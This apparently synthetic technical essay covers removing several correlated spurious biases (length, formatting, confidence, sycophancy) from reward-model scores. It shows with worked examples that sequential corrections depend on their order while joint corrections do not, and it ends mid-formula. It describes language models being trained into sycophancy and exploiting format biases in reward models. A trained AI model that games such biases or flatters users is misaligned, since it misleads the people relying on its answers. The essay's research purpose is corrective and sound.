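# Removing several spurious features from a reward signal when the biases depend on one another

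## How reward models come to favour surface features, and why the biases are corrected one at a time

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how good the answer is. Developers train language models on these scores because people cannot grade answers quickly or cheaply enough to keep up with training. The score is meant to measure the true reward, or quality, which nobody can observe directly. Developers instead observe which of two answers a person picked. Reward models are trained on these picks, so they learn to reward quality along with other features that tended to be more common in the picked answers, such as length, bullet points, agreement with the user, and a confident tone.

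A surface feature is spurious if changing it, with the other features held fixed, changes the score but not the true reward. Researchers have published dozens of methods for correcting reward models, and many of them correct for a single feature, often length. But real answers tend to have several spurious features, and correcting for one can change how much the score depends on the others.

### Learning a score from comparisons

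Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, two answers, and a label for the answer that an annotator chose. Most reward models turn scores into predictions with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparison:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.

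The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes nothing. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the score. The labels also don't record why one answer was preferred. If the better answer in every training pair were also the longer one, a network that only counted words would rank every pair correctly, and more data of the same kind would never reveal that it was relying on length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that preference data can leave a spurious feature indistinguishable from a relevant one, however large the sample.

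Real preference data are less lopsided than that, but they still favour some surface features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used training collection. It found that when only one of the two answers had list-style formatting, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models exaggerated this preference. On pairs built to differ mainly in one feature, the feature's presence correlated on average at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model.

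Reward models come to favour agreement with the user in the same way. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 human-labelled pairs of answers in terms of 23 features, then fitted a regression to predict which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), biased examples making up less than 1% of the data were enough to give a reward model a significant format bias.

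### How developers use the score

The best-known use is reinforcement learning. Call the language model in training the policy $\pi$, and the fixed copy from which it started $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

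The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

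This objective has an exact optimum:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

A small bias can matter because the optimal policy depends exponentially on the score. If the starting model would produce two versions of an answer equally often, and one scores an extra half point for its bullet points, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy produces the bulleted version $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as often as the plain one. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it pushes in the same direction. The penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the score, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

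Best-of-N selection samples N answers to a prompt, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the language model's weights. Lamparth and colleagues use 64 candidates in their tests. Only differences between answers to the same prompt affect the selection.

Reward models are also used to label data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no reward model in the training loop. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, took about 60,000 prompts with five answers each and scored the answers with a reward model. For each prompt, they labelled the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Any bias in the scores therefore carries over into the next model's training data.

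Best-of-N selection and this kind of labelling use only the order of the scores, so a bias can decide the outcome even if it shifts the scores only slightly. Shinoda and colleagues give an example in which a reward model scores two explanations of why leaves change colour in autumn. The longer one has bold text and several paragraphs, and it credits the change to an invented "autumn hormone". It scores −3.0312, against −3.0468 for a short and correct explanation. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap gives the wrong answer only a 50.4% chance of being preferred, yet a procedure that keeps the top score would always choose it over the correct one. The format biases studied in *From Lists to Emojis* were easy to exploit through both best-of-N selection and iterative DPO, because changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its content.

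### How one answer can collect several bonuses

In an invented example, a user writes that water seems to boil below 100 °C in the mountains and asks for the boiling point at 3,000 metres. A plain answer is "Roughly 90 °C, because the air pressure is lower." A dressed-up answer opens with "You're absolutely right, great thinking!", states that water boils there at "exactly 90 °C", and then adds three bullet points saying that pressure falls with altitude, that lower pressure means a lower boiling point, and that the water therefore boils at 90 °C and not at 100 °C.

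The second answer tells the user nothing useful that the first left out. It is arguably a little worse, because the true figure shifts with the weather and "exactly" hides that. A biased reward model might nonetheless add up the differences like this (the numbers are invented too):

| Change to the plain answer | Effect on the score | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | +0.4 | More words |
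| Repeating the conclusion | +0.3 | More words |
| Opening with agreement and praise | +0.2 | More words |
| "Exactly" in place of "roughly" | +0.3 | A hedge disappears |

The dressed-up answer leads by 1.2 points, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that an annotator would choose it 77% of the time. Three of the four changes also lengthen the answer (right-hand column), so a plot of this model's scores against word count will show a length effect that comes partly from lists and flattery.

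### Biases that strong reward models still show

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four at or near the top of a public leaderboard and one older. The older model still rewards padding. Several of the newer ones penalise length instead, and their accuracy drops when the correct answer is the wordy one. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, so the reversal looks like overcorrection.

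List formatting is harder to classify because it is partly informative, sometimes indicating quality and sometimes only inflating the score. The models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests chose the structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time, but human judges mostly agreed with them, and for reward models the rate of disagreement was only about 15%. Preferences for jargon and vagueness are harder to justify, since the reward models contradicted the human majority on those more than half the time. Punctuation can matter too. One seven-billion-parameter model that Shinoda and colleagues examined picked the better answer in 91% of pairs where that answer had more exclamation marks, and in 71% of pairs where it had fewer.

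To measure how much reward models favour agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the model ranked the correct answer first when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. The models also favoured a confident tone, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

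The same study found two biases that earlier work on reward models had not described. Scores depend on where the correct option appears in a list of choices, with deviations of 2% to 28% across positions. They also vary with how closely an answer resembles the writing of particular language models. This effect is weak on average (a correlation of about 0.1) but reaches 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

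Test sets also have surface patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, ran an automated search over RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models, and found that length thresholds, list counts and markdown headers are associated with the chosen or the rejected answer in some of its subsets. They did not test any reward model on these patterns, but one could gain or lose accuracy on the benchmark through its response to formatting alone.

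### Why the fixes come one after another

Developers often discover a bias only after training, when they read the policy's outputs. Lamparth and colleagues argue that repeated patching is unavoidable when answers can't be checked automatically, because nobody can specify such a reward correctly on the first attempt. For example, a team might notice that answers have grown long, correct for length, train again, and then find another bias in the new answers.

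Researchers have also tended to study the biases one at a time. In October 2023 Shen and colleagues published a remedy for length alone, and in the same month Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy to preference data. A study of lists, bold text and emojis followed in 2024, and one of answer position in 2026. Bharadwaj and colleagues observe that earlier work had mostly documented each bias in isolation. The effort involved reinforces this habit, because correcting a known bias takes less work than searching for unknown ones. Shinoda and colleagues point out that most existing remedies require training a reward model, and that a newly found bias can then require new data or a redesigned network.

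A correction can enter at five points:

- Data: add or rebalance training pairs so that the feature stops predicting the winner. Bharadwaj and colleagues add pairs in which the chosen answer beats a rejected answer rewritten to show more of the bias.
- Training objective: change what the reward model learns from the same pairs. Shen and colleagues train a small second network alongside the main one to absorb the effect of length, then discard it.
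- Internal activations: edit the numbers inside a finished reward model that encode the feature, as Fein and colleagues do by deleting the component along a chosen direction.
- Finished score: subtract something from the output. A simple length penalty takes off 0.001 points per character, while a more flexible version estimates the effect of length by regression and subtracts that.
- Policy training: leave the reward model alone and penalise the feature in the loss that trains the language model.

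Correcting the data or the training objective requires retraining the reward model, or at least fine-tuning it. Corrections to activations or finished scores work on an existing model, so developers can quickly add one after another, such as a length penalty and then an edit for overconfidence. Each correction usually comes with evidence about its own target. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published remedies and found that most were not tested for effects on other features of the policy's answers.

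Corrections may interfere with one another. When Shinoda and colleagues suppressed five format biases together, accuracy fell slightly on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, and they suspect that the corrections interacted. The boiling-water example suggests how this could happen. Correcting for length first also removes part of the bonus for lists, because lists add words, so the list correction is then estimated from scores that have already changed. Correcting for lists first would likewise change the scores used to estimate the length correction. This raises the question of when correcting biases one after another gives the same result as correcting them together.

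## Subtracting one bias after another from the score

The simplest way to correct a finished score is to estimate how much it rises with a feature and subtract that amount. When biases are correlated, subtracting marginal reliances (slopes that ignore the other features) one after another usually gives a different score for each order. Subtracting partial reliances (slopes with the other listed features held fixed) gives the same score in any order, provided they are all estimated from the same set of answers.

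An invented example shows both cases. Suppose a developer standardises length $L$ and expressed confidence $C$, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and finds a correlation of 0.6 between them. The reward model's score is

$$s = q + L + 0.5C$$

where $q$ is the true reward and has no relation to either feature. An answer one standard deviation longer than average collects a bonus of one point, and an answer one standard deviation more confident collects half a point. A perfect correction would leave $q$.

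### The same two corrections in two orders

Start with length. Because $L$ has variance 1, the marginal reliance on length equals the covariance between score and length:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s, L) = 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.3$$

The actual length bonus is 1, and the other 0.3 comes from confidence, since longer answers in this example also tend to sound more confident. Subtracting $1.3L$ leaves $q - 0.3L + 0.5C$, which has zero covariance with length. The developer then measures the confidence bonus in this new score and gets $0.5 - 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.32$. That is less than the actual bonus of 0.5 because the new penalty on length falls mostly on confident answers. Subtracting $0.32C$ leaves $q - 0.3L + 0.18C$.

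Starting with confidence gives a marginal reliance of $0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1$, and the same procedure leads somewhere else:

| Step | Score afterwards | Covariance with length | Covariance with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | $q + L + 0.5C$ | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Length first: subtract $1.3L$ | $q - 0.3L + 0.5C$ | 0 | 0.32 |
| Then subtract $0.32C$ | $q - 0.3L + 0.18C$ | −0.192 | 0 |
| Confidence first: subtract $1.1C$ | $q + L - 0.6C$ | 0.64 | 0 |
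| Then subtract $0.64L$ | $q + 0.36L - 0.6C$ | 0 | −0.384 |

Neither order recovers $q$, and the sign of each remaining bias depends on the order. If two answers have equal quality and confidence but one is a standard deviation longer, correcting length first puts the longer answer 0.3 points behind, while correcting confidence first puts it 0.36 points ahead. If they have equal quality and length but one is a standard deviation more confident, the more confident answer ends up 0.18 points ahead when length is corrected first and 0.6 points behind when confidence is. Best-of-N selection would therefore pick opposite answers from the same pair, depending only on which bias the developer corrected first.

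In both orders, the feature corrected last has zero covariance with the score, but the feature corrected earlier no longer does. A developer who tests only the latest correction won't notice this.

Some algebra shows where the leftover comes from. Write $b_L$ and $b_C$ for the two bonuses and $\rho$ for the correlation. Subtracting the marginal reliance on length replaces the length coefficient with $-\rho\, b_C$, whatever it was before. One full pass that starts with length therefore leaves

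$$q - \rho\, b_C\, L + \rho^2\, b_C\, C$$

The original length bonus $b_L$ has dropped out, so the size of the leftover depends only on the bias that the developer corrects second. Correcting length first left less bias in the example because length was the stronger bias. This suggests that, with two features, the developer should correct the stronger bias first. But the developer needs the partial reliances to know which bias is stronger, and could subtract those directly. The leftover covariance with length is $-\rho(1-\rho^2)\, b_C$. It vanishes when the features are uncorrelated and is largest at a correlation of about 0.58, so the example is close to the worst case for a single pass.

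The sign of the correlation also matters. Hedging adds words, so confident answers could easily be shorter than hesitant ones, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that penalising length discourages hedging. With the same bonuses but a correlation of −0.6, the marginal reliance on confidence is $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$. A developer who starts with confidence sees what looks like a slight penalty on it, and "correcting" this penalty raises the confidence bonus from 0.5 to 0.6. Correcting length next leaves $q + 0.36L + 0.6C$, which still rewards both features. Starting with length leaves $q + 0.3L + 0.18C$. Both orders therefore undercorrect, whereas with a positive correlation each order leaves a penalty on the feature corrected first and a bonus on the other.

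### Repeating the corrections

A developer who notices that length has drifted can correct it again. After the first length-first pass the score is $q - 0.3L + 0.18C$, and its marginal reliance on length is −0.192. Subtracting that (which means adding $0.192L$) changes the length coefficient to −0.108. The marginal reliance on confidence is now $0.18 - 0.108 \times 0.6 = 0.1152$, and subtracting it leaves

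$$q - 0.108L + 0.0648C$$

The second pass multiplies each coefficient by 0.36, the square of the correlation. A third pass leaves about $-0.039L + 0.023C$. The coefficients in the confidence-first sequence shrink at the same rate, from $0.36L - 0.6C$ to about $0.13L - 0.22C$. Both sequences approach $q$, so the order affects the result only when the developer stops early.

Statisticians call this loop backfitting. It works for any number of features, provided none is an exact linear combination of the others. More strongly correlated features take more passes. At a correlation of 0.6, five passes reduce the confidence coefficient to less than 1% of the original bonus. The same reduction takes 22 passes at 0.9 and 230 at 0.99.

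Extra passes take almost no compute if the developer only subtracts numbers from stored scores, but they take a lot if each correction involves another round of training. Retraining also changes the policy's answers, so each pass estimates its slopes on different data and the guarantee of convergence no longer applies.

### When the order makes no difference

If the features are uncorrelated, marginal and partial reliance are equal. With $\rho = 0$, the developer measures 1 for length and 0.5 for confidence, and subtracting either bias doesn't change the measurement of the other.

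If they are correlated, a joint regression reaches $q$ in one step. It finds the two slopes $g_L$ and $g_C$ that account for both covariances at once:

$$g_L + 0.6\, g_C = 1.3$$
$$0.6\, g_L + g_C = 1.1$$

The solution is $g_L = 1$ and $g_C = 0.5$, which are the actual bonuses. These are also the partial reliances, which a developer can calculate one at a time. For length, the developer first removes the part that confidence predicts, leaving $L - 0.6C$. This remainder has variance $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$, and its covariance with the score is $1.3 - 0.6 \times 1.1 = 0.64$. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a slope of 1. By the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, a standard result, this shortcut always agrees with the joint regression. Lamparth and colleagues relate their correction to this theorem.

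They state the general case for any number of features. Put the features into a vector $\Phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K)$ and take all averages over the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and answers on which the developer estimates the correction. The vector of partial reliances is

$$g = G^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi s], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[\Phi \Phi^{\top}]$$

and the correction for feature $i$ replaces $s$ with $s - g_i \phi_i$. According to their Lemma 3.6, this sets the reliance on feature $i$ to zero and leaves the reliance on every other listed feature exactly as it was. The proof takes one line. Subtracting $g_i \phi_i$ changes $\mathbb{E}[\Phi s]$ by $-g_i$ times the $i$-th column of $G$, and multiplying that column by $G^{-1}$ gives a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros everywhere else. The corrections therefore don't interfere with one another. Any sequence of them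 ends at $s - \sum_i g_i \phi_i$, the same score that joint removal gives.

After the partial correction for length, the example score is $q + 0.5C$. The length bonus is gone, but the score's covariance with length is still 0.3 because longer answers tend to be more confident and the score still rewards confidence. A developer who plots the new score against length will see an upward slope and may conclude that the correction was too weak. Subtracting another $0.3L$ would flatten the plot but give $q - 0.3L + 0.5C$, the overcorrected score from the first row of the length-first sequence. A flat plot is the right test of a length correction only after the correlated biases have also been removed.

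The lemma also depends on which features the developer lists. If the developer omits confidence, nothing is held fixed, and the "partial" reliance on length is the marginal 1.3. More generally, a listed feature absorbs part of the effect of any unlisted bias correlated with it.

The lemma also assumes a single audit distribution. The invented score is exactly linear, so its partial reliances would be 1 and 0.5 on any set of answers where $q$ stayed unrelated to both features. Real scores are unlikely to be linear. If a length bonus levels off, for example, the slope is steep among short answers and shallow among long ones. Lamparth and colleagues stress that reliance is a property of the score, the features and the distribution together, not of the reward model alone. If a team corrects length on last month's answers, retrains the policy and then corrects confidence on the new answers, it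 estimates each slope on a different distribution, so the order can matter again.

### Two limits of joint removal

Joint removal recovered $q$ in the example because $q$ had no relation to length. Suppose instead that longer answers really are somewhat better, so that $q = u + 0.4L$, with $u$ unrelated to both features. The score is now

$$s = u + 1.4L + 0.5C$$

The joint regression estimates a length slope of 1.4 and subtracts all of it, leaving $u$. This removes $0.4L$ of real quality along with $1.0L$ of bias, so an answer no longer gets credit for being fuller. More data would not help separate the two, because the scores and features determine only their total of 1.4. Separating them requires outside information about the true reward, such as careful human ratings of answers that differ in length.

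Sequential marginal corrections do worse here than the joint correction. Relative to the new $q$, correcting for length first leaves an error of $-0.7L + 0.18C$, with a variance of 0.37, and correcting for confidence first leaves $0.104L - 0.84C$, with a variance of 0.61. The joint correction leaves $-0.4L$, with a variance of 0.16.

The other limit comes from estimation. A regression learns the separate effect of length only from answers whose length differs from what their confidence would predict. That part of length has variance $1 - \rho^2$, so the variance of the estimated slope grows by a factor of

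$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

compared with uncorrelated features. The factor is about 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. With 400 answers and a standard deviation of 1 for $q$, the standard error of the length slope is about 0.06 at the lowest of these correlations and 0.35 at the highest. In the latter case an estimate of 0.65 or 1.35 would be unremarkable, although the actual bonus is 1.

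When the regression overestimates either the length slope or the confidence slope, it usually underestimates the other by a similar amount, so their sum stays close to 1.5. This does little harm on the audit distribution, where length and confidence almost always rise and fall together. The error becomes visible on answers where the two differ, such as a long and hesitant one.

When two features have a correlation of exactly 1, the split between them has no unique answer. Lamparth and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no listed feature is redundant. Word count and character count would nearly break that assumption, so a developer would do better to merge them. For two distinct features that nearly always occur together, the remedy is more varied data, such as short confident answers and long hesitant ones written for the purpose.

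Marginal slopes don't have this instability, because each regression uses all the variation in its feature. They are precise, but the quantity they estimate mixes the two biases. Repeated passes converge to the joint estimate, including its errors, and they converge slowly exactly when that estimate is unreliable.

### Post-hoc calibration by local regression

Subtracting a straight line assumes that each extra word earns the same bonus. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, dropped this assumption and subtracted a curve. They write the score as

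$$r(x) = r^{*}(x) + b(c(x))$$

where $x$ is a prompt with its answer, $c(x)$ is a measurable characteristic such as length in characters, $b$ is a bias that depends on that characteristic alone, and $r^{*}$ is the calibrated reward they want to recover.

The simpler of the two methods estimates the bias at a given length by averaging the scores of answers of similar length. The more robust one is locally weighted regression. For each answer, it takes a fixed fraction of the data nearest in length, gives closer answers more weight, and fits a straight line. It takes the line's value at the answer's length, then repeats the fit a few times, giving less weight to answers whose scores lie far from the curve. The final fitted value is the estimated bias, and the calibrated score is the original score minus that value. The method needs no retraining or new labels, and calibrating 300,000 answers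 takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

All of this rests on an independence assumption. For any two lengths $c_1$ and $c_2$, the average difference in calibrated reward between answers of those lengths must be zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^{*}(x_1) - r^{*}(x_2) \mid c(x_1) = c_1,\ c(x_2) = c_2\big] = 0$$

If this holds, the whole curve is bias and the developer can safely remove it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail. For example, if every prompt asked for the most concise answer, quality would depend on length. They multiply the curve by a constant before subtracting it, so a user with outside knowledge can remove more or less of it. In the example with $q = u + 0.4L$, a joint correction would need a constant of about 0.71, which removes 1.0 of the 1.4.

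A correlated second bias breaks the assumption that calibrated reward is unrelated to length in another way. The method allows for only one biased characteristic, so everything else in the score counts as calibrated reward, including the confidence bonus. In the original example, that makes $r^{*} = q + 0.5C$, which varies with length even though $q$ does not. If length and confidence follow a joint normal distribution, the average score at each length is $1.3L$. Local regression on length would estimate that line and subtract it, as the first marginal correction did, leaving a length penalty of 0.3 alongside the confidence bonus.

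A correlation test would not reveal the length penalty, because another bias can mask it and leave the correlation near zero. Across 33 reward models, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.293 to 0.023, but the method is designed to produce that result.

Accuracy gives a more independent check. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, local regression on length raised the average score of the 33 models by 2.93 points. When Huang and colleagues instead calibrated for markdown, counting headers, lists and bold text, the average gain was 1.86 points. These gains are hard to interpret because the benchmark itself is biased towards short answers. Always choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time overall, and 90% of the time in the Chat Hard subset. Huang and colleagues got their best average result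 by subtracting 1.4 times the estimated length bias, which they link to the benchmark's bias. Some of the gain may therefore come from moving the models towards that bias.

They also used calibrated scores to label training pairs for DPO. Compared with labels from the original scores, these labels raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and about 7 for a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. This rate measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers after adjusting for their length. The Llama model's answers shrank from about 2,400 characters to about 1,860. Lamparth and colleagues later re-tested the method under best-of-N selection and got more mixed results.

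Huang and colleagues report the test most relevant to dependent biases in an appendix. They calibrated for length and markdown together by placing each answer on a plane, with standardised length on one axis and standardised markdown count on the other, and fitting the local regression to neighbours. The average gain was 2.58 points, more than for markdown alone but less than for length alone. They suggest this is because length and markdown may be correlated, which their method does not address, and because ordinary distance on the plane treats the two features as equally important.

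Correlation between length and markdown can explain why the gains don't add up, but it can't by itself explain why adding markdown made the result worse, because a joint regression can handle correlated features, as the worked example shows. Answers with more markdown tend to be longer, so subtracting the marginal effect of markdown also removes part of the length bias, and much of the 1.86-point gain may have come from that. Once the regression accounts for length, the remaining markdown effect may include some real information about quality, since structure often helps a reader, and removing that information would reduce accuracy. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the 0.35-point gap is small. It also doesn't test whether the order of subtraction matters, because the two-feature calibration is one joint fit.

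### Fairness corrections for several attributes

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have studied a closely related problem. A model that predicts income may give different scores to men and women and to different racial groups, and a developer may want to remove both differences. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023) claim in *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes* that correcting for the attributes one at a time gives the same final predictions whatever the order. This appears to contradict the worked example.

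Their target is demographic parity, which means that the scores have the same distribution in every group. For one attribute, the correction replaces a person's score $f(x,a)$ with

$$f_B(x,a) = \Big(\sum_{a'} p_{a'}\, Q_{a'}\Big)\big(F_a(f(x,a))\big)$$

Here $F_a$ converts the score into a rank within the person's own group $a$, $Q_{a'}$ gives the score at that rank in group $a'$, and $p_{a'}$ is that group's share of the population. For example, a woman at the 30th percentile of women's scores receives the weighted average of the 30th-percentile scores for women and for men. The distribution of the corrected scores is called a Wasserstein barycentre. If the original model was optimal, this correction gives the smallest expected squared error of all predictions that satisfy demographic parity.

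With two attributes, the joint correction applies the same formula to every combination, such as women in the racial minority and men in the majority. The proof that order doesn't matter starts from the joint average over the four combined groups. One can compute this average by first averaging over gender within each racial group, using that group's gender shares, and then averaging over race. Swapping the two stages gives the same answer, because a weighted average doesn't depend on how one brackets the terms.

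That argument is sound, but every stage in it uses the combined groups, so it describes one joint correction carried out in stages. The formula Hu and colleagues give for each step of their sequence instead compares groups defined by a single attribute, pooling everyone within each group regardless of their other attribute. This is the counterpart of marginal reliance. The two procedures agree when the attributes are independent and each shifts the score by a fixed amount, but they may differ when the attributes are correlated.

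The worked example becomes a counterexample if $L$ and $C$ each take only the values +1 and −1, their correlation stays at 0.6, and both bonuses are scaled down until they are small compared with the spread of $q$. Matching the distributions of two groups then does little more than subtract each group's average score. The arithmetic from the table still holds, with all the coefficients scaled down in proportion, so the two orders again end at different scores. The proof therefore shows that a joint correction can be split into stages in any order, but not that single-attribute corrections commute when the attributes depend on each other.

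The experiments by Hu and colleagues also leave open whether the order of correction matters when the biases depend on one another. By their description, they draw each sensitive attribute in the synthetic data independently, so no order effect of this kind should appear. Their real data come from the US census and cover 600,041 people, with gender and race as the attributes. Correcting for both reduced the measured unfairness from 0.378 to 0.019 and increased the mean squared error from 0.547 to 0.596, and the final result was the same in both orders. But gender and race are probably close to independent in a large sample of working adults, while length and confidence, or length and list formatting, may be far from independent.

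Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues (2025) repeat the claim about order in their paper on *EquiPy*, a software package built on this method, and use the same single-attribute formula for each step. The package can also plot unfairness and accuracy along every possible order of the attributes, so a user with strongly correlated attributes can check whether the paths end at the same point.

The fairness work shows that the intermediate steps matter. In the census data, women outside the racial minority lost predicted income when Hu and colleagues corrected for race alone, while women in the minority gained from both corrections. Stopping after one correction is therefore a choice about who benefits. The same problem arises with reward models. In the worked example, a developer who stops after the marginal length correction penalises long answers more than concise ones of the same quality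 and confidence.

Joint correction also becomes harder as attributes are added, because the number of combined groups grows exponentially and some groups contain very few people. Fernandes Machado and colleagues give this as a reason for working on one attribute at a time. A joint regression on length and confidence similarly has too little data when few answers are both long and hesitant.

The goals of the two fields differ in one respect. Demographic parity requires scores to be independent of gender even if gender helps to predict income, and Hu and colleagues accept the resulting loss of accuracy. A reward model is supposed to track quality, so removing the $0.4L$ that longer answers deserve for their quality is an error.

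### Evidence on order from reward models

A brief search found no published experiment that varies the order of corrections on a reward model, though a few studies come close. Huang and colleagues tested a fixed length penalty followed by local regression on length, but only in that order and only for that feature. The combination did slightly better than local regression alone on RewardBench, with an average gain of 3.11 points. It did worse on the AlpacaEval benchmark, where they measured how much a language model's win rate changed when they told the model to be brief or detailed. The win rate changed more with the combined correction than with local regression alone for seven of eight reward models, and by the same amount for the eighth. So even two corrections for the same bias can work against each other.

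Shinoda and colleagues suppressed five format biases together, so their results don't isolate the effect of order. Five separate corrections could be applied in 120 different orders. A researcher could test the effect directly with little effort by scoring one fixed set of answers, subtracting two marginal reliances in each order, and counting the pairs in which the preferred answer changes between the two orders.

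Before Fein and colleagues delete several directions from a model's internal activations, they use Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation to make the directions perpendicular to one another. Deleting one direction then leaves the components along the others unchanged, so the order of the deletions cannot affect the result.

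## Removing several directions from a reward model's internal activations

No simple formula measures hedging or flattery the way a character count measures length, but a reward model's activations (the numbers each layer computes from the text) often carry information about these features. A developer can look for the direction in the activations that carries a feature and remove it. If the directions for two biases overlap, the result of removing one and then the other depends on the order, as it does when subtracting correlated biases from a finished score. The order doesn't matter if the developer removes everything the two directions span, with equal strength for both.

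### Finding a direction and deleting it

Fein and colleagues edit the last layer. After the network reads a prompt and an answer, this layer holds a vector $h$, often with several thousand numbers. A small final component, the reward head, turns $h$ into the score. In most current reward models the head is linear, so the score is $s = w^{\top}h + b$, with fixed weights $w$ and a constant $b$.

To find a feature's direction, they average the activations of answers that have the feature, subtract the average for answers that lack it, and scale the result to length 1:

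$$p = \frac{\bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-} \rVert}$$

This is a difference-of-means probe. For length, they took correct solutions to grade-school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model rewrite them to an average of 477 words. For hedging, they compared a plain answer with the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Because both versions share their content, the difference between them should contain little apart from the feature, so the pairing largely controls for other features, as a regression does by holding them fixed. However, the rewriting prompt asked for more explanation and detail, so the length direction may also capture thoroughness.

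Null-space projection then deletes the component of the activation that lies along $p$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The strength $\alpha$ is 1 for full deletion. With a linear head, the edited score is

$$s' = s - \alpha\,(w^{\top}p)(p^{\top}h)$$

Projection in the last layer is therefore another way of subtracting a bias from the score. The component $p^{\top}h$ replaces the measured feature, and the head's weights set the size and sign of the correction, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance whether the model rewards or penalises the feature.

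### Deleting two directions that overlap

Suppose the length direction $p_L$ and the confidence direction $p_C$ have an overlap $p_L^{\top}p_C$ of 0.6, and an answer's activation has a component of 1 along each. Deleting the length direction gives $h - p_L$. The component along confidence drops from 1 to 0.4, because the two directions share 0.6. Deleting the confidence direction next gives $h - p_L - 0.4p_C$, whose component along length is

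$$1 - 1 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = -0.24$$

The edit has reintroduced a length component with the opposite sign. If the deletions are done in the reverse order, the −0.24 component lies along confidence instead. Each repetition of the pair of deletions multiplies the remaining component by 0.36, the same rate at which repeated subtraction converged for finished scores with a correlation of 0.6.

Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation avoids this. It keeps $p_L$, removes from $p_C$ the part that lies along $p_L$, and rescales what is left:

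$$q = \frac{p_C - 0.6\,p_L}{0.8}$$

Deleting $p_L$ and $q$ removes the plane that contains both original directions. Starting from confidence would produce a different pair of perpendicular vectors, but they span the same plane, so the edited activation is identical. In this example, the edited activation is $h - 0.625p_L - 0.625p_C$, which has no component along either feature. The same holds for any number of directions and any common strength $\alpha$, because $\alpha$ removes the same fraction of every component in the space they span. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024) uses the same step to erase several concepts from an image generator.

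Order matters again if the strengths differ. Suppose the developer wants to delete length completely and confidence by half, which should leave components of 0 and 0.5. Gram-Schmidt assigns the part that the two directions share to whichever comes first, so that part receives the first direction's strength:

| Procedure | Component left along length | Component left along confidence |
|---|---|---|
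| No edit | 1 | 1 |
| Delete length, then confidence | −0.24 | 0 |
| Delete confidence, then length | 0 | −0.24 |
| Gram-Schmidt, both at full strength | 0 | 0 |
| Gram-Schmidt from length, confidence at half strength | 0 | 0.2 |
| Gram-Schmidt from confidence, confidence at half strength | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A formula in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) offers a way round this. Put the directions into the columns of a matrix $C$, let $G = C^{\top}C$ hold their overlaps, and compute

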